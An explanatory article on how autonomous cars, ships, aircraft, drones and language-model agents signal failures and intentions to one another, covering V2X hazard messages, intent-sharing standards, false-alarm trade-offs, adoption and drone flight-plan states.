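# Should AI agents announce their own coming failures and intentions to other agents?

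## What failure signals and intention signals are, and why their use is disputed

A failure signal is a message that a machine sends to others sharing its space or task to report that it has failed, is failing or expects to fail. An intention signal reports what the machine plans to do next. Cars, ships, aircraft and drones use both in some form, and developers are now designing such signals for language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and to act through tools. Engineers disagree about who should receive these signals, how much they help, and whether anyone should rely on them.

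Suppose a car breaks down in its lane just beyond a bend while a second car approaches at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s). If its driver, human or machine, needs 1.5 seconds to react, the second car travels 50 m before it starts to brake. Braking at a steady 7 m/s² takes another 33.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 79 m, so the car needs about 129 m to stop.

Suppose the bend hides the obstacle until the car is 90 m away. The car travels 50 m while the driver reacts, which leaves 40 m for braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(33.3² − 2 × 7 × 40) = 23.5 m/s, about 84 km/h. A radio message received 500 m before the obstacle gives the driver 15 seconds at unchanged speed, and braking gently at 1.3 m/s² is then enough to stop in time.

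The message could come much later and still work. The car needs 129 m to stop and the driver can see 90 m ahead, so a warning 1.2 seconds before the obstacle comes into view would be just enough to prevent the crash. But the same arithmetic supports doing without messages. A car that took the bend at 95 km/h could stop within the distance its driver can see, whether or not the broken-down car had a working radio.

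### Reports, plans, requests and orders

Agents on that road could send several kinds of message. The broken-down car can transmit its position and a speed of zero, which is a report of its present state; the receiver has to work out that the lane is blocked. It can also send a failure signal that reports the breakdown, and it might have sent one when the engine began to lose power, half a minute earlier. The approaching car can send an intention signal that it will move to the left lane in three seconds. It can also ask a car already in that lane to leave a gap, which is a request for agreement and achieves little until the other car answers. A roadside unit with the authority to do so can order both moving cars to slow to 60 km/h.

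The engineering version of this list is standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). The vehicle standards body SAE issued it in 2020 and last revised it in April 2025. It covers communication between machines in traffic but does not prescribe a radio protocol. It sorts cooperation into four classes.

| Class | Name | What the message carries | In the breakdown example |
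|---|---|---|---|
| A | Status-sharing | What the sender is doing and perceives now | A stationary car is blocking the right lane |
| B | Intent-sharing | What the sender plans to do | The approaching car will change lanes in three seconds |
| C | Agreement-seeking | A joint plan, which others accept or reject | The approaching car asks its neighbour for a gap |
| D | Prescriptive | An instruction that the receiver has agreed in advance to follow | The roadside unit orders both cars to slow down |

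The classes differ mainly in what they require of the receiver. Under Class B, the receiver has no obligations, and *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that the sender carries out its planned trajectory however the receiver responds. Class C adds proposals about what another agent should do. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, contrasts "What I want you to do" with "What I plan to do". In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. In many protocols, a car shares its preferred trajectory so that others might make room, and *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) counts this as seeking agreement even though the message looks like a plan.

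Class D cooperation gives the receiver no choice. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), the receiver need not be willing at the time, as long as there is a prior understanding that certain parties will follow certain commands. This authority can be narrow. In the *CoSafe* (2026) design, every automated car near a roadside unit uploads its status (position, heading and speed) and its intent (planned trajectory) at each time step. The unit relies on this data to issue orders, and it sends a replacement trajectory only to the cars it has flagged as unsafe.

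ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, has no separate class for failure signals. It classes the hazard message (DENM), the European standard message for events such as a broken-down vehicle, as status-sharing, and turn signals as intent-sharing. Status-sharing suits a breakdown that has already happened, but a forecast of failure fits neither class well. It concerns the future, so it is not status, and nobody plans to break down, so it is hardly intent. A car can avoid this problem by reporting a present symptom, such as falling oil pressure, and leaving the forecast to whoever receives the report.

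### Who hears the signal, and whether there is time to send it

A car stranded beyond a bend cannot identify the cars approaching it, so a broadcast suits its warning. A broadcast goes to every receiver in range without naming one, including cars that have already passed. The lane change calls for an addressed message, sent to one named receiver, because the approaching car needs a particular neighbour to reply and make a gap. Status and intent mostly suit broadcast, and agreements and orders mostly suit addressed messages, but there are exceptions. For example, ETSI describes a roadside unit that broadcasts an offer to coordinate, which the vehicles concerned can accept or decline.

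Whether a failing system sends a signal depends on how it fails. An overheating engine may allow a minute's warning, but a violent collision allows none and may also destroy the radio. The hardest case is a fault that the system does not detect. For example, a car whose position estimate has drifted by one lane will keep broadcasting the wrong position, on schedule and in the correct format.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) provides a general vocabulary for these differences. In a halt failure, the service stops; if there is no output at all, the failure is silent. In an erratic failure, the output continues but is wrong. Either kind is signaled if a mechanism inside the system detects the failure and issues a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. In an inconsistent, or "Byzantine", failure, some users receive correct service while others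 do not, so two honest observers can disagree about whether anything is wrong.

Language-model agents are prone to failing without signaling it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes a message that loses some of its required evidence on the way to the agent that must verify it. The message is still syntactically valid, the verifying agent accepts it, and the work continues with no immediate failure signal.

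A system that stops suddenly can still signal its failure if the transmitter is separate from the part that breaks. Most light aircraft in the United States carry an emergency locator transmitter, a battery-powered beacon that switches itself on under the forces of a crash. It then transmits for at least 48 hours, according to *Emergency Services Available to Pilots*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The same guidance says that even if no beacon is heard, a search begins when a pilot who filed a flight plan fails to respond within half an hour of the expected arrival. An Air Force review of 325 search missions found that without a flight plan, 36 hours normally pass before the family's concern sets off an alert. The flight plan is an intention signal that lets others recognize a pilot's later silence as a sign of possible trouble.

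### False alarms and misses

A signalling mechanism can produce a false alarm, which is a signal of a failure that doesn't happen, or a miss, which is a failure that no signal announced. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose a system estimates its probability of failure as *p*, a needless warning does harm *F*, and an unannounced failure does harm *M* that a warning would prevent. Warning then does less expected harm than staying silent whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should warn at a probability of about one in a thousand, so it may send hundreds of false alarms for every real failure even if it follows this rule perfectly.

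The history of aircraft beacons suggests that each false alarm does more harm as false alarms accumulate, though the formula treats that harm as fixed. Older beacons, on 121.5 MHz, produced so many false alerts, with no quick way to check them, that American rescuers normally wait for other evidence, such as an overdue aircraft, which can take hours. Newer beacons, on 406 MHz, carry a code that identifies the registered owner, so a rescue centre can telephone to ask whether the aircraft is in its hangar. According to FAA guidance, rescuers respond to these alerts within minutes. Part of the difference is that satellites stopped monitoring the older frequency in 2009. Waiting is still a reasonable reaction to a signal that is usually wrong, but it delays help for people who really have crashed.

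False alarms are hard to count when agents forecast their own failures. A car that predicts engine failure, pulls over and cools down may never fail, and the outcome alone doesn't show whether its signal was a false alarm or a success.

### Older human practice

Drivers, sailors and pilots had conventions for signalling failures and intentions long before machines did. Restricting when a signal may be used helps preserve its meaning. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, the Vienna treaty behind many national traffic codes, permits hazard lights only to warn of a particular danger, such as a broken-down vehicle that is obstructing others. French law requires them when a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, particularly near bends, and bans any use outside the listed cases, according to The Connexion's *Driving in France*.

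Spain has since connected the signal to a network. The traffic authority DGT (2025) announced that from 1 January 2026 drivers must carry a connected warning beacon, the V-16, instead of reflective triangles. Besides flashing, the beacon reports the stopped vehicle, and DGT passes the information to navigation apps and on-board computers so that approaching drivers can slow down or change lanes. In August 2026 the Guardia Civil, which polices Spanish highways, warned that the light is not always visible and that triangles are still useful, according to Diario de León's *La Guardia Civil avisa* (2026). A triangle can be placed back up the road, before a bend, while the beacon sits on the car's roof and its radio message helps only drivers with a device that can receive it.

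The rules for ships are more detailed. A vessel "not under command", meaning one that exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre as the rules require, shows two red lights, one above the other, or two balls by day. The duty to keep clear then passes to ships under power, under sail or engaged in fishing. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), which prints the international rules beside the American inland ones, distinguishes these signals from distress signals, which call for help.

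Ships also use whistles to signal what they are doing or intend to do. At sea, one short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard", which is a plain report. On American inland waters, the same blast means "I intend to leave you on my port side". This is a proposal, and the other vessel, if it agrees, must sound the same signal back before the two pass. A captain who confuses the two sets of rules may mistake a proposal for a decision. Any crew that doubts what the other vessel is doing must sound at least five short, rapid blasts.

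Pilots in trouble alert a coordinator instead. They set the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers ground radar, to code 7700, which normally triggers an alarm at every control position in the radar facility. The controllers then deal with the other traffic.

### Four answers, five disputes

Designers of autonomous systems have arrived at four main answers:

- Warn everyone in range. The sender cannot know who is about to come round the bend, one more radio message is cheap, and receivers it does not concern can ignore it.
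- Publish plans in advance. Warnings arrive once something has gone wrong, whereas known plans let others avoid the conflict altogether. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, start from the premise that vehicles can coordinate only if they know one another's intentions accurately.
- Speak only to the party in conflict. Bystanders who react to a message can create new conflicts, so the two that must act should settle it between them, as airliners do through the collision avoidance system TCAS.
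- Watch, and do not depend on announcements. The worst failures may be those the sender cannot report, so each system should judge the others from outside, with its own sensors or by noticing missed heartbeats, the regular messages that mean "I am still working".

The last position has some unexpected support. SAE states in J3216 that nothing in the document should suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe. The ship rules, which also prescribe lights and whistle signals, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. Many systems combine all four answers, but their designers still have to decide which one must keep the system safe when the others fail. That decision depends on five questions.

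An agent can only announce a failure it can foresee. An engine with a pressure gauge is well placed to do this, but a language model that is confidently wrong may not be, and an outside observer may predict its failure better. *Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates which agents in a group will fail before they exchange any messages. It uses mismatches between each agent's role and its task, along with who talks to whom. Its average AUROC was 84.6%, meaning that it ranks a faulty agent as riskier than a sound one about 85% of the time. That is good enough for screening, but it doesn't show how well the agents would have predicted their own failures.

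Warnings also help only if the agents receiving them act on them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 456 records of runs in which language-model agents failed to communicate or deliberate properly. In 156 of them, agents accepted weak reasoning without enough scrutiny or made poor use of strong evidence. In only 29, one part of the system held relevant information but did not pass it on clearly. If that pattern holds elsewhere, more announcements would address the less common problem.

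Signals can also be forged. Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but an authenticated car can still report an obstacle that is not there. Receivers therefore need a way to check the content too, as the rescue centre does when it telephones the owner.

A sender that knows the truth may still have reason to misreport it. Other ships must give way to a ship showing two red lights, so a crew in busy waters could gain by showing them without cause. A car could likewise gain by announcing a false brake fault if other cars then cleared its lane. A sender may also have reason to hide a real fault that would take the vehicle out of service. How much sincerity matters depends on who owns the agents and whether their interests conflict.

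Liability for a crash can depend on whether a warning was sent, whether it was true and how the receiver responded. If the second car receives the message at 500 m and does not slow down, its operator looks responsible. If the message was false and another car hit the second car from behind as it braked, the sender looks responsible. If no message came, the answer depends on whether the second car was entitled to expect one. Nothing in the ship rules excuses a vessel, its owner or its crew for neglecting an ordinary precaution. Similarly, FAME requires every automated car taking part in agreement-seeking to operate competently whatever the others do.

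## Warning everyone in range: hazard messages between vehicles

European engineers designed the hazard message (DENM) for cases like the car stranded beyond a bend. The car broadcasts it to an area of road, and each vehicle that receives it checks whether the warning applies to it. ETSI's *Decentralized Environmental Notification Service* (2024) specifies the message and how other stations (suitably equipped cars, roadside units and traffic centres) pass it on. *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Stationary Vehicle Warning* (2020) sets out when a stationary car sends one. It was published by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, which vehicle makers founded in 2002 to promote direct radio links between cars.

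A vehicle that broadcasts a warning doesn't have to work out who is at risk, and the warning also reaches drivers who can't detect the hazard with their own eyes or sensors. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, loses more than half its range when fog cuts visibility below 200 m, according to research cited in *Study on Dynamic V2X Use Cases* (2026), a report from 5GAA, an association of carmakers, mobile operators and chip suppliers.

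How early a warning must arrive depends on how quickly the driver reacts and how hard they brake. 5GAA modelled a car travelling at 80 km/h behind another that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a hazard. A driver who takes 2.4 seconds to react and brakes moderately, at 4 m/s², needs 117 m to stop after the message arrives. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs 60 m. A message sent early enough for the slower driver to stop also protects the quicker one.

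Supporters add that a warning costs almost nothing. According to 5GAA, the owner of a direct V2X radio (V2X is messaging between vehicles and their surroundings) pays once for the equipment, and further warning services add benefits at no extra cost. The claim leaves out the price of the radio. 5GAA found the overall costs and benefits so hard to quantify that it compared them only qualitatively.

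### From dashboard light to broadcast

Suppose the car's oil pressure collapses half a minute before it stops. A red warning symbol appears on the dashboard, so the car has evidence of a failure while it is still moving, but it doesn't send a breakdown message yet. The consortium's rules also require the car to be stationary with its hazard lights on, and a 30-second timer to run out, before it sends one. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019), which covers the same warning, defines stationary as a speed of 8 cm/s or less.

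The timer shortens if the car seems likely to stay stopped. Selecting "park", putting the gearbox in neutral, applying the parking brake and unfastening a seat belt each take off ten seconds. Opening a door, the boot or the bonnet, or switching off the ignition, ends the wait. Each of these must last at least three seconds to count. If the car moves or the hazard lights are turned off during the countdown, the car cancels the detection and sends no message.

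This wait can matter far more than any radio delay. Traffic at 120 km/h covers a kilometre in 30 seconds. If the driver stays still and belted, every approaching car within a kilometre at the moment of the breakdown reaches the obstacle before the first hazard message goes out. If the driver opens the door after five seconds, the broadcast starts after eight seconds, which is still too late for cars within about 270 m.

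The rules delay warnings to avoid false alarms. A car that rolls to the hard shoulder with a red light showing, or stops briefly with its hazard lights on at the back of a queue, does not alarm everyone behind it. But the nearest drivers, who have the least time, get no benefit from the hazard message. Their cars have to infer danger from a reported speed of zero in the routine status messages that European cars with V2X radios send up to ten times a second.

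A car that fires its airbags or belt tighteners sends a post-crash message without waiting for a timer, and the message covers a radius of up to 5 km instead of 1 km. But the consortium does not require the system to survive the crash, so the worst collisions may produce no message.

### What the message contains

A DENM has a header and up to four parts, which ETSI calls containers. For a breakdown, the main fields are as follows.

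| Container | Field | Content for a broken-down car |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Event identifier | The sender's temporary identity plus a sequence number |
| Management | Detection time, reference time | When the car detected the event, and when it generated this version of the message |
| Management | Event position | Where the car stands |
| Management | Relevance distance and direction | Less than 1,000 m; approaching traffic only if a barrier divides the road, otherwise all traffic |
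| Management | Validity | 30 seconds with the ignition on, 900 seconds with it off |
| Situation | Information quality | A level from 1 to 3 |
| Situation | Cause and sub-cause | 94 (stationary vehicle) and 2 (breakdown) |
| Location | Trace, heading, road type | The path the car took to this point, its direction and the kind of road |
| À la carte | Lane, time stationary | The lane, if a sensor has identified it, and the minutes since the car stopped |

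Information quality rates the strength of the evidence that the car has broken down. At level 1, the timer ran its full 30 seconds with no further sign. Level 2 requires one of the weaker signs, such as the parking brake, and level 3 requires one of the stronger ones, such as an open door. The level does not measure how dangerous the obstacle is.

A receiving car can compare its own path with the trace to check whether it is heading for the obstacle, and then decide whether to warn its driver. Identifying the obstacle's lane is harder, because the sender may report its lane only if an on-board sensor, such as a camera or radar, has identified it. The consortium rules out estimates from satellite positioning and a digital map. Without such a sensor, the field stays empty, and a driver on a three-lane motorway learns that there is a stationary car ahead but not which lane to avoid.

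The sender also signs the message so receivers can check that its certificate permits this type of warning. Cars change their temporary identity from time to time to protect privacy, but a car reporting a breakdown postpones the change.

### Repeating, relaying and ending a warning

The car repeats its message every second so that vehicles entering the area receive it. Every 15 seconds it sends an update with new times and, if the evidence has changed, a new quality level. Each version is valid for 30 seconds, so the warning does not lapse if an update is slightly late.

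The system is weakest when the driver switches off the ignition. The car immediately sends an update valid for 900 seconds, because it may be unable to send another. But this long validity helps only vehicles that have received the message, and at 120 km/h they will pass the obstacle within about 30 seconds. If the radio loses power after the update, a driver who arrives ten minutes later receives no warning unless another station has kept rebroadcasting it.

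ETSI covers this case with an optional procedure called keep-alive forwarding, and its example is a broken-down vehicle that stops transmitting. Another station stores the message and resends it if it receives nothing about the event from the original sender or another forwarder for a certain time. It may do this only inside the area concerned and while the message is valid. The original message must also contain a transmission interval, but the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium does not include one in its list of fields for a breakdown. Other cars therefore do not resend the message of a car that sends only the listed fields. A road operator can still broadcast its own warning from a roadside unit.

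A warning expires at the end of its validity period unless the sender cancels it sooner with a short message that refers to the original event identifier. A broken-down car cancels its warning if it has been moving for five seconds, if it is more than 500 m from where it stopped (perhaps on a tow truck), or if its hazard lights go off. So a driver who switches off the lights to save a weak battery also withdraws the radio warning, even though the car is still blocking the lane.

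A negation, by contrast, comes from a different station. In ETSI's example, one car reports black ice and drives on, and a later car finds the ice gone at the same place. The second car can send a negation with the identifier and latest reference time of the first car's message, and receivers that trust it can discard the warning.

The consortium forbids negations for broken-down vehicles. One good reason would be that a passing car can easily miss an obstacle in another lane and wrongly cancel a true warning. The drawback is that if a car's radio fails just after it sends a 15-minute warning, and a tow truck then removes the car, no other vehicle can withdraw the warning.

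### The American message and its event flags

American V2X cars handle a breakdown more simply. They send the Basic Safety Message, defined in SAE's standard J2735, about ten times a second. It reports the car's position, speed, heading, acceleration, brake status and size. An optional extension contains single-bit event flags, including ones for hazard lights, hard braking, a flat tyre, airbag deployment and a disabled vehicle.

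A flag adds almost nothing to the load on the radio channel, because the car is sending the message anyway. But the flag has no relevance area, validity time or event identifier. The receiver has to work out whether the warning is relevant from the two cars' positions and movements, and other stations have no separate event to relay or negate. The warning also stops if the sender's battery dies.

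The European design can preserve a warning after its original sender stops transmitting, which is an advantage for failure signals. But the breakdown rules show that this works only if another sender takes over.

### What trials have measured

Much of the measured evidence concerns whether and how quickly messages arrive. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know What, Know Why*, report a test at a T-junction in Wuhan, where 200 roadside units imitated dense traffic. At ranges up to 50 m, more than 95% of messages arrived. That may be enough at a junction, but a car at 120 km/h needs about 129 m to stop, so the test does not show whether warnings would arrive in time on a motorway.

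Transmission delay seems to be a minor problem. In a laboratory test reported by 5GAA, direct V2X radio delivered messages in 13 to 28 milliseconds. A car at 120 km/h travels less than a metre in 28 milliseconds. The engineers connected the radios by cable and left the channel otherwise empty, so conditions in real traffic would be less favourable. Over a public 4G network in Detroit, a round trip to a nearby server took 13.8 milliseconds on average.

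These tests leave out the driver. A message can arrive on time and still fail because the driver ignores it, misreads it or has learned to distrust it. 5GAA's stopping distances do not show how real drivers respond, because its engineers chose the reaction times and braking rates.

Claims about crashes avoided are mostly projections. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated in 2014 that two V2X warnings for junctions could prevent up to 592,000 crashes a year in the United States. A trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had already put V2X equipment in nearly 3,000 vehicles, but the estimate is for a whole national fleet and does not count crashes that the trial prevented. It also concerns crossing and turning cars, so it is of little use for judging warnings about breakdowns.

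CARIAD's *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), an article from Volkswagen's software company, argues for V2X using the example of a car that breaks down just after a sharp curve. Its headline calls for even more caution, because 45,000 is the article's approximate figure for all rear-end collisions in 2024. The headline would be correct only if warnings prevented every one of them.

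### Crowded channels and needless braking

If every vehicle broadcasts, messages can interfere with one another. 5GAA simulated this on a grid of city streets where buildings block the direct path between cars. At a distance of about 77 m, a single message got through 99.8% of the time with 118 vehicles on the grid, but only 88% of the time with 2,360.

Vehicles usually compensate for lost messages by repeating them. In 5GAA's junction scenario, a warning would be useful to the driver for 0.74 seconds, enough time to send seven messages. Treating each loss as independent, 5GAA calculated that the chance of losing all seven is about one in a hundred million, even in the densest traffic. But a building or lorry that blocks the first message may well block the next six, so the real risk could be much higher. Repetition works better for breakdown messages, which the broken-down car sends once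 a second, because an approaching car changes position between messages.

Most of the load comes from routine status messages. At ten messages a second each, 2,360 cars across the grid produce 23,600 a second, while a broken-down car adds one. Hazard messages become a burden when many cars report the same event, as they might at the end of a traffic jam.

Under the European Commission's rules, a car that has reported a dangerous end of queue must wait 60 seconds before it reports another. It also normally needs more evidence than its own braking. Even if it brakes sharply and slows from over 80 km/h to 30 km/h or less within ten seconds, it sends a message only if something else indicates a queue. For example, its sensors may detect the queue, or it may detect at least three other cars with their hazard lights on.

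A different objection, from Sun and colleagues, is that many V2X warnings give no context, so vehicles slow down whether or not the hazard lies in their path. When a roadside unit detects a pedestrian, for instance, it sends every nearby vehicle the same alert, and the resulting slowdown can spread. The researchers propose sending a description of the scene instead, so that the car can display the hidden pedestrian on a screen. In their simulations, traffic flowed more smoothly with this system, especially where cars were still adjusting their distances from one another. It made less difference at the centre of a junction, where cars had to give way regardless.

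The objection is fair for brief alerts but weaker for a DENM, which gives a cause, a direction and a trace that the receiver can use to work out that the warning doesn't apply to it. Sun and colleagues are also promoting a rival system, and their comparison assumes that drivers respond cautiously to an ordinary warning even when it doesn't concern them, though real drivers might ignore it. Their argument is somewhat more convincing on motorways, where the missing lane information means a driver in a clear lane may brake for a car two lanes away.

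### Who has the radios

Low adoption is a more serious problem than congestion. Juan Alamo, a safety engineer at Toyota, said Europe had 2.5 million vehicles with such equipment and around 3,000 roadside units, according to Traffic Technology Today. The European Union alone has roughly 250 million cars, so about one car in a hundred can take part. Volkswagen made most of the equipped cars. In *A milestone for greater road safety*, the company announced in October 2025 that it had built more than two million of them for Europe, with the system standard on some and optional on others.

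A direct warning works only if both cars have a radio. If a share *p* of cars is equipped and the radios are spread evenly, the chance that a given pair can communicate is *p*². That is one in 10,000 when 1% of cars have radios, one in 100 when 10% do, and one in four when half do. At 1%, warnings would prevent only four or five of 45,000 rear-end collisions, even if they prevented every one between two equipped cars. Early buyers get little for their money, which helps explain why carmakers hesitate. One panellist at the event where Alamo spoke said that nobody would be interested in the next generation of direct V2X without a real business case.

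Road operators can improve these odds. When a roadside unit or a roadworks trailer sends the warning, only the receiving car needs a radio, so the chance rises from *p*² to *p*, or from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Volkswagen Group's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports that the German motorway operator has equipped more than 1,000 roadworks trailers and that Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network. Spain's V-16 beacon reaches drivers through navigation apps, so the receiving car needs no special radio.

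Regulators have tried to speed up adoption, with little success. The European Commission's 2019 regulation would have set common rules for V2X services without forcing carmakers to install them. EU member states blocked it that July, amid a dispute over whether to favour a Wi-Fi-based radio or a cellular one. A car with one type of radio cannot receive direct messages from a car with the other.

In January 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring V2X radios in all new light vehicles in the United States. In 2020 the FCC, the communications regulator, reassigned more than half of the radio band reserved for such messages to other uses, including Wi-Fi. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2023, and the FCC adopted final rules for cellular V2X in the rest of the band in 2024. Without a mandate, American deployment depends on carmakers' choices and on state and city projects.

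China has relied on safety ratings. Its new-car assessment programme, C-NCAP, added V2X to its tests in 2024, including a collision warning at motorway speeds, and 5GAA expects stricter requirements in 2027. Sun and colleagues report that several manufacturers responded by announcing cars with built-in cellular V2X. A rating encourages carmakers to fit the radio but does not require it, and it does nothing for cars already on the road. 5GAA expects Europe's equivalent, Euro NCAP, to look for V2X messages that trigger braking, as well as warnings, by 2029.

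Automated taxis could be useful senders of hazard messages, since a fleet operator can equip every car at once. But there is little public evidence that the big fleets send or act on these messages. Waymo, the largest American operator, built its driving system around the car's own cameras, radar and lidar.

The European trigger rules would also fit such a taxi badly. An empty taxi has nobody to unfasten a belt or open a door, so it would show fewer of the signs that shorten the timer. If it stopped because its software could not interpret the road, there might be no red symbol on the dashboard. It would then count as an ordinary stopped vehicle and, if it switched on its hazard lights, would broadcast cause 94 with sub-cause 0, which means no reason is available.

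## Publishing plans in advance: shared trajectories for cars and drones

Hazard messages do not cover what a working car will do next. Without an intention signal, a car preparing to change lanes has to predict nearby vehicles' movements from their positions and speeds. A lorry closing on slower traffic may be about to brake or pull out, and for a moment both look the same from outside. Supporters of intent-sharing point out that the lorry's planning software has already selected a manoeuvre, so the lorry could broadcast it.

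For cars, sharing planned trajectories is still mostly limited to draft standards and simulations. Drone operators are further ahead. In parts of the United States, rival delivery companies automatically compare their flight plans before take-off.

### Plan messages between cars

SAE published an American standard for these messages, J3186, in 2023. It defines the Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message (MSCM), in which the sender's planned path is optional. ETSI has been drafting a European counterpart, the Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM). ETSI has also added a field for a planned path to the newer version of the routine status message that European cars already send. According to Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, this field is also optional, and a car would include the path about once a second.

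The American and European designs differ in how cars reach agreement. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* describes SAE's method as explicit, because the cars negotiate a particular manoeuvre and finish with confirmation that all of them have accepted it. In the European draft, a car broadcasts both the path it plans and the path it would prefer. Agreement in such a scheme is implicit. A neighbouring car accepts by changing its own planned path, and the first car infers acceptance from the change. This needs fewer kinds of message, but the neighbour may have changed its path for an unrelated reason.

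### A lane change, step by step

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues built a version of the explicit method into a traffic simulator. A car requests help only if it expects to benefit from changing lanes within the next five seconds and a neighbour is in the way. The change must also become safe if that neighbour brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. This delays the neighbour only slightly. It slows by about 7 km/h and, five seconds after it starts to brake, is 9 m further back than it would otherwise have been.

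If both tests are met, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The car sends a request every 100 milliseconds.
2. The neighbour sends a response. If none arrives within one second, the car gives up.
3. The car starts to change lanes and sends a confirmation every 100 milliseconds until it has finished.
4. The attempt fails if it takes over three seconds longer than the car first estimated, or if unexpected traffic makes the car change its mind.

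The one-second limit matches a recommendation in *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers*, whose reasoning is that traffic can change too much during a longer negotiation.

The cars' published plans matter for the two tests that come before these four steps, because both tests depend on a forecast of where the surrounding vehicles will be. The four steps themselves don't require published plans.

### What better forecasts achieved in simulation

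The simulated road was a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction. Four in five vehicles were cars, with a preferred speed of around 120 km/h, and the rest were lorries, with a preferred speed of about 80 km/h. The researchers tried two traffic densities, with and without a stationary vehicle blocking the right-hand lane. In the baseline runs, each car assumed that its nearest neighbours would hold their current speeds. In the other runs, each car had access to the plans of the vehicles around it.

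| Road | Vehicles per km of lane | Successful attempts, constant speed assumed | Successful attempts, plans known | Failed attempts per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 57% | 85% | 3.1, falling to 0.7 |
| Clear | 25 | 41% | 79% | 5.2, falling to 1.6 |
| Right lane blocked | 15 | 55% | 85% | 3.6, falling to 1.0 |
| Right lane blocked | 25 | 47% | 79% | 5.0, falling to 1.6 |

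Negotiations rarely broke down. The failures came after the neighbour had agreed, mostly because the traffic did something the first car had not predicted.

Completed lane changes rose less than the percentages suggest, from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour on the clear road at the lower density. Knowing the plans mainly stopped cars from requesting lane changes that would have failed. This is still useful, because each failed attempt can make a neighbouring car brake unnecessarily.

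Real cars would probably gain less. The researchers computed the movements of vehicles up to 500 m ahead using the same model that controlled the simulated traffic, rather than taking each plan from a received message. The cars could therefore predict almost perfectly what other vehicles would do, including how they would react to one another. The baseline was also crude. Assuming constant acceleration gave similar results, but forecasting software trained on real traffic might have narrowed the gap.

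The simulation also assumed that every vehicle took part and that every plan was honest. At the lower density, 500 m of a three-lane carriageway holds about 22 vehicles. If one car in a hundred has a suitable radio, as in Europe today, there is about an 80% chance that none of those 22 could publish a plan.

*Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* considers several ways to handle this early period. Carmakers could install the equipment now and activate it by software update once enough cars have it. Road authorities could reserve lanes for cooperating cars, but this would take road space from everyone else and probably cause traffic jams from the start.

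### Drone flights as blocks of airspace and time

Under ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually known as F3548, a drone operator describes each flight as an "operational intent". This consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. The start is the earliest the drone might enter the block, and the end is the latest it might leave. A delivery flight needs a chain of overlapping blocks along its route, while a drone inspecting a building site might need only one large block.

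The operator files this plan through a traffic service supplier, which may be another company or the operator's own software. Suppose drone A's plan includes a block over a park from 10:02:00 to 10:02:40. Drone B's operator then asks for a block that overlaps it in space and starts at 10:02:30. The plans conflict because the blocks share some airspace for ten seconds, even though the drones might have passed well apart.

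The flight with higher priority, as defined by the regulator, takes precedence in such a conflict. Between flights of equal priority, some regulators may allow the overlap as long as both operators know about it. Otherwise the plan filed first stands, and drone B's supplier has to find another route or time. ASTM lets the supplier choose how to search for one.

The suppliers compare plans without a central controller, using a shared directory that records roughly where each plan lies and which supplier holds the details. Drone B's supplier looks up the area, finds drone A's supplier and asks it for the exact blocks. When drone B's supplier files its own plan, it must include the current version number of every relevant plan nearby, which proves that it has checked against up-to-date information.

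Only the supplier that draws up the blocks needs to know how accurately each model of drone flies and how wind affects it. The other suppliers just check for overlaps. If operators published a simple route instead, every supplier would need this knowledge.

### When a drone departs from its plan

Every plan has a state, which shows other suppliers how much they can rely on it. A plan is Accepted once its supplier has checked it for conflicts and made it available to others. It becomes Activated when the operator reports that the flight is starting or the supplier detects that the drone has moved.

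The next two states are failure signals. A plan becomes Nonconforming if the drone strays outside its blocks or tries to start too early or too late. The supplier then adds a temporary block that covers where the drone is likely to go while it recovers. Once the drone is back inside a conflict-free plan, the supplier removes the temporary block and returns the plan to Activated.

Contingent means that the drone can no longer keep to its plan. The pilot or software that detects a loss of control can declare this. As a last resort, the supplier declares it automatically when a drone has been Nonconforming for too long. The supplier then replaces all the original blocks with new ones that show where the drone may travel. A Contingent plan can never become Activated again, so it can only be ended.

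Others can learn of a drone's failure even if the drone doesn't detect it. If the supplier relies on position reports and they stop for longer than a set time, the supplier treats the drone as Nonconforming and alerts the others. This works for a drone whose radio has died, but not for one that reports the wrong position, because that drone will appear to be following its planned route.

The alert goes to suppliers with flights that overlap the new blocks or lie close to them, and to any that have subscribed to updates about the area. These suppliers may also ask for the drone's live position, which they cannot do during normal flight. New flights must avoid both the original blocks and the added ones while these remain in force. If another drone is already in the air, its operator decides whether to reroute it.

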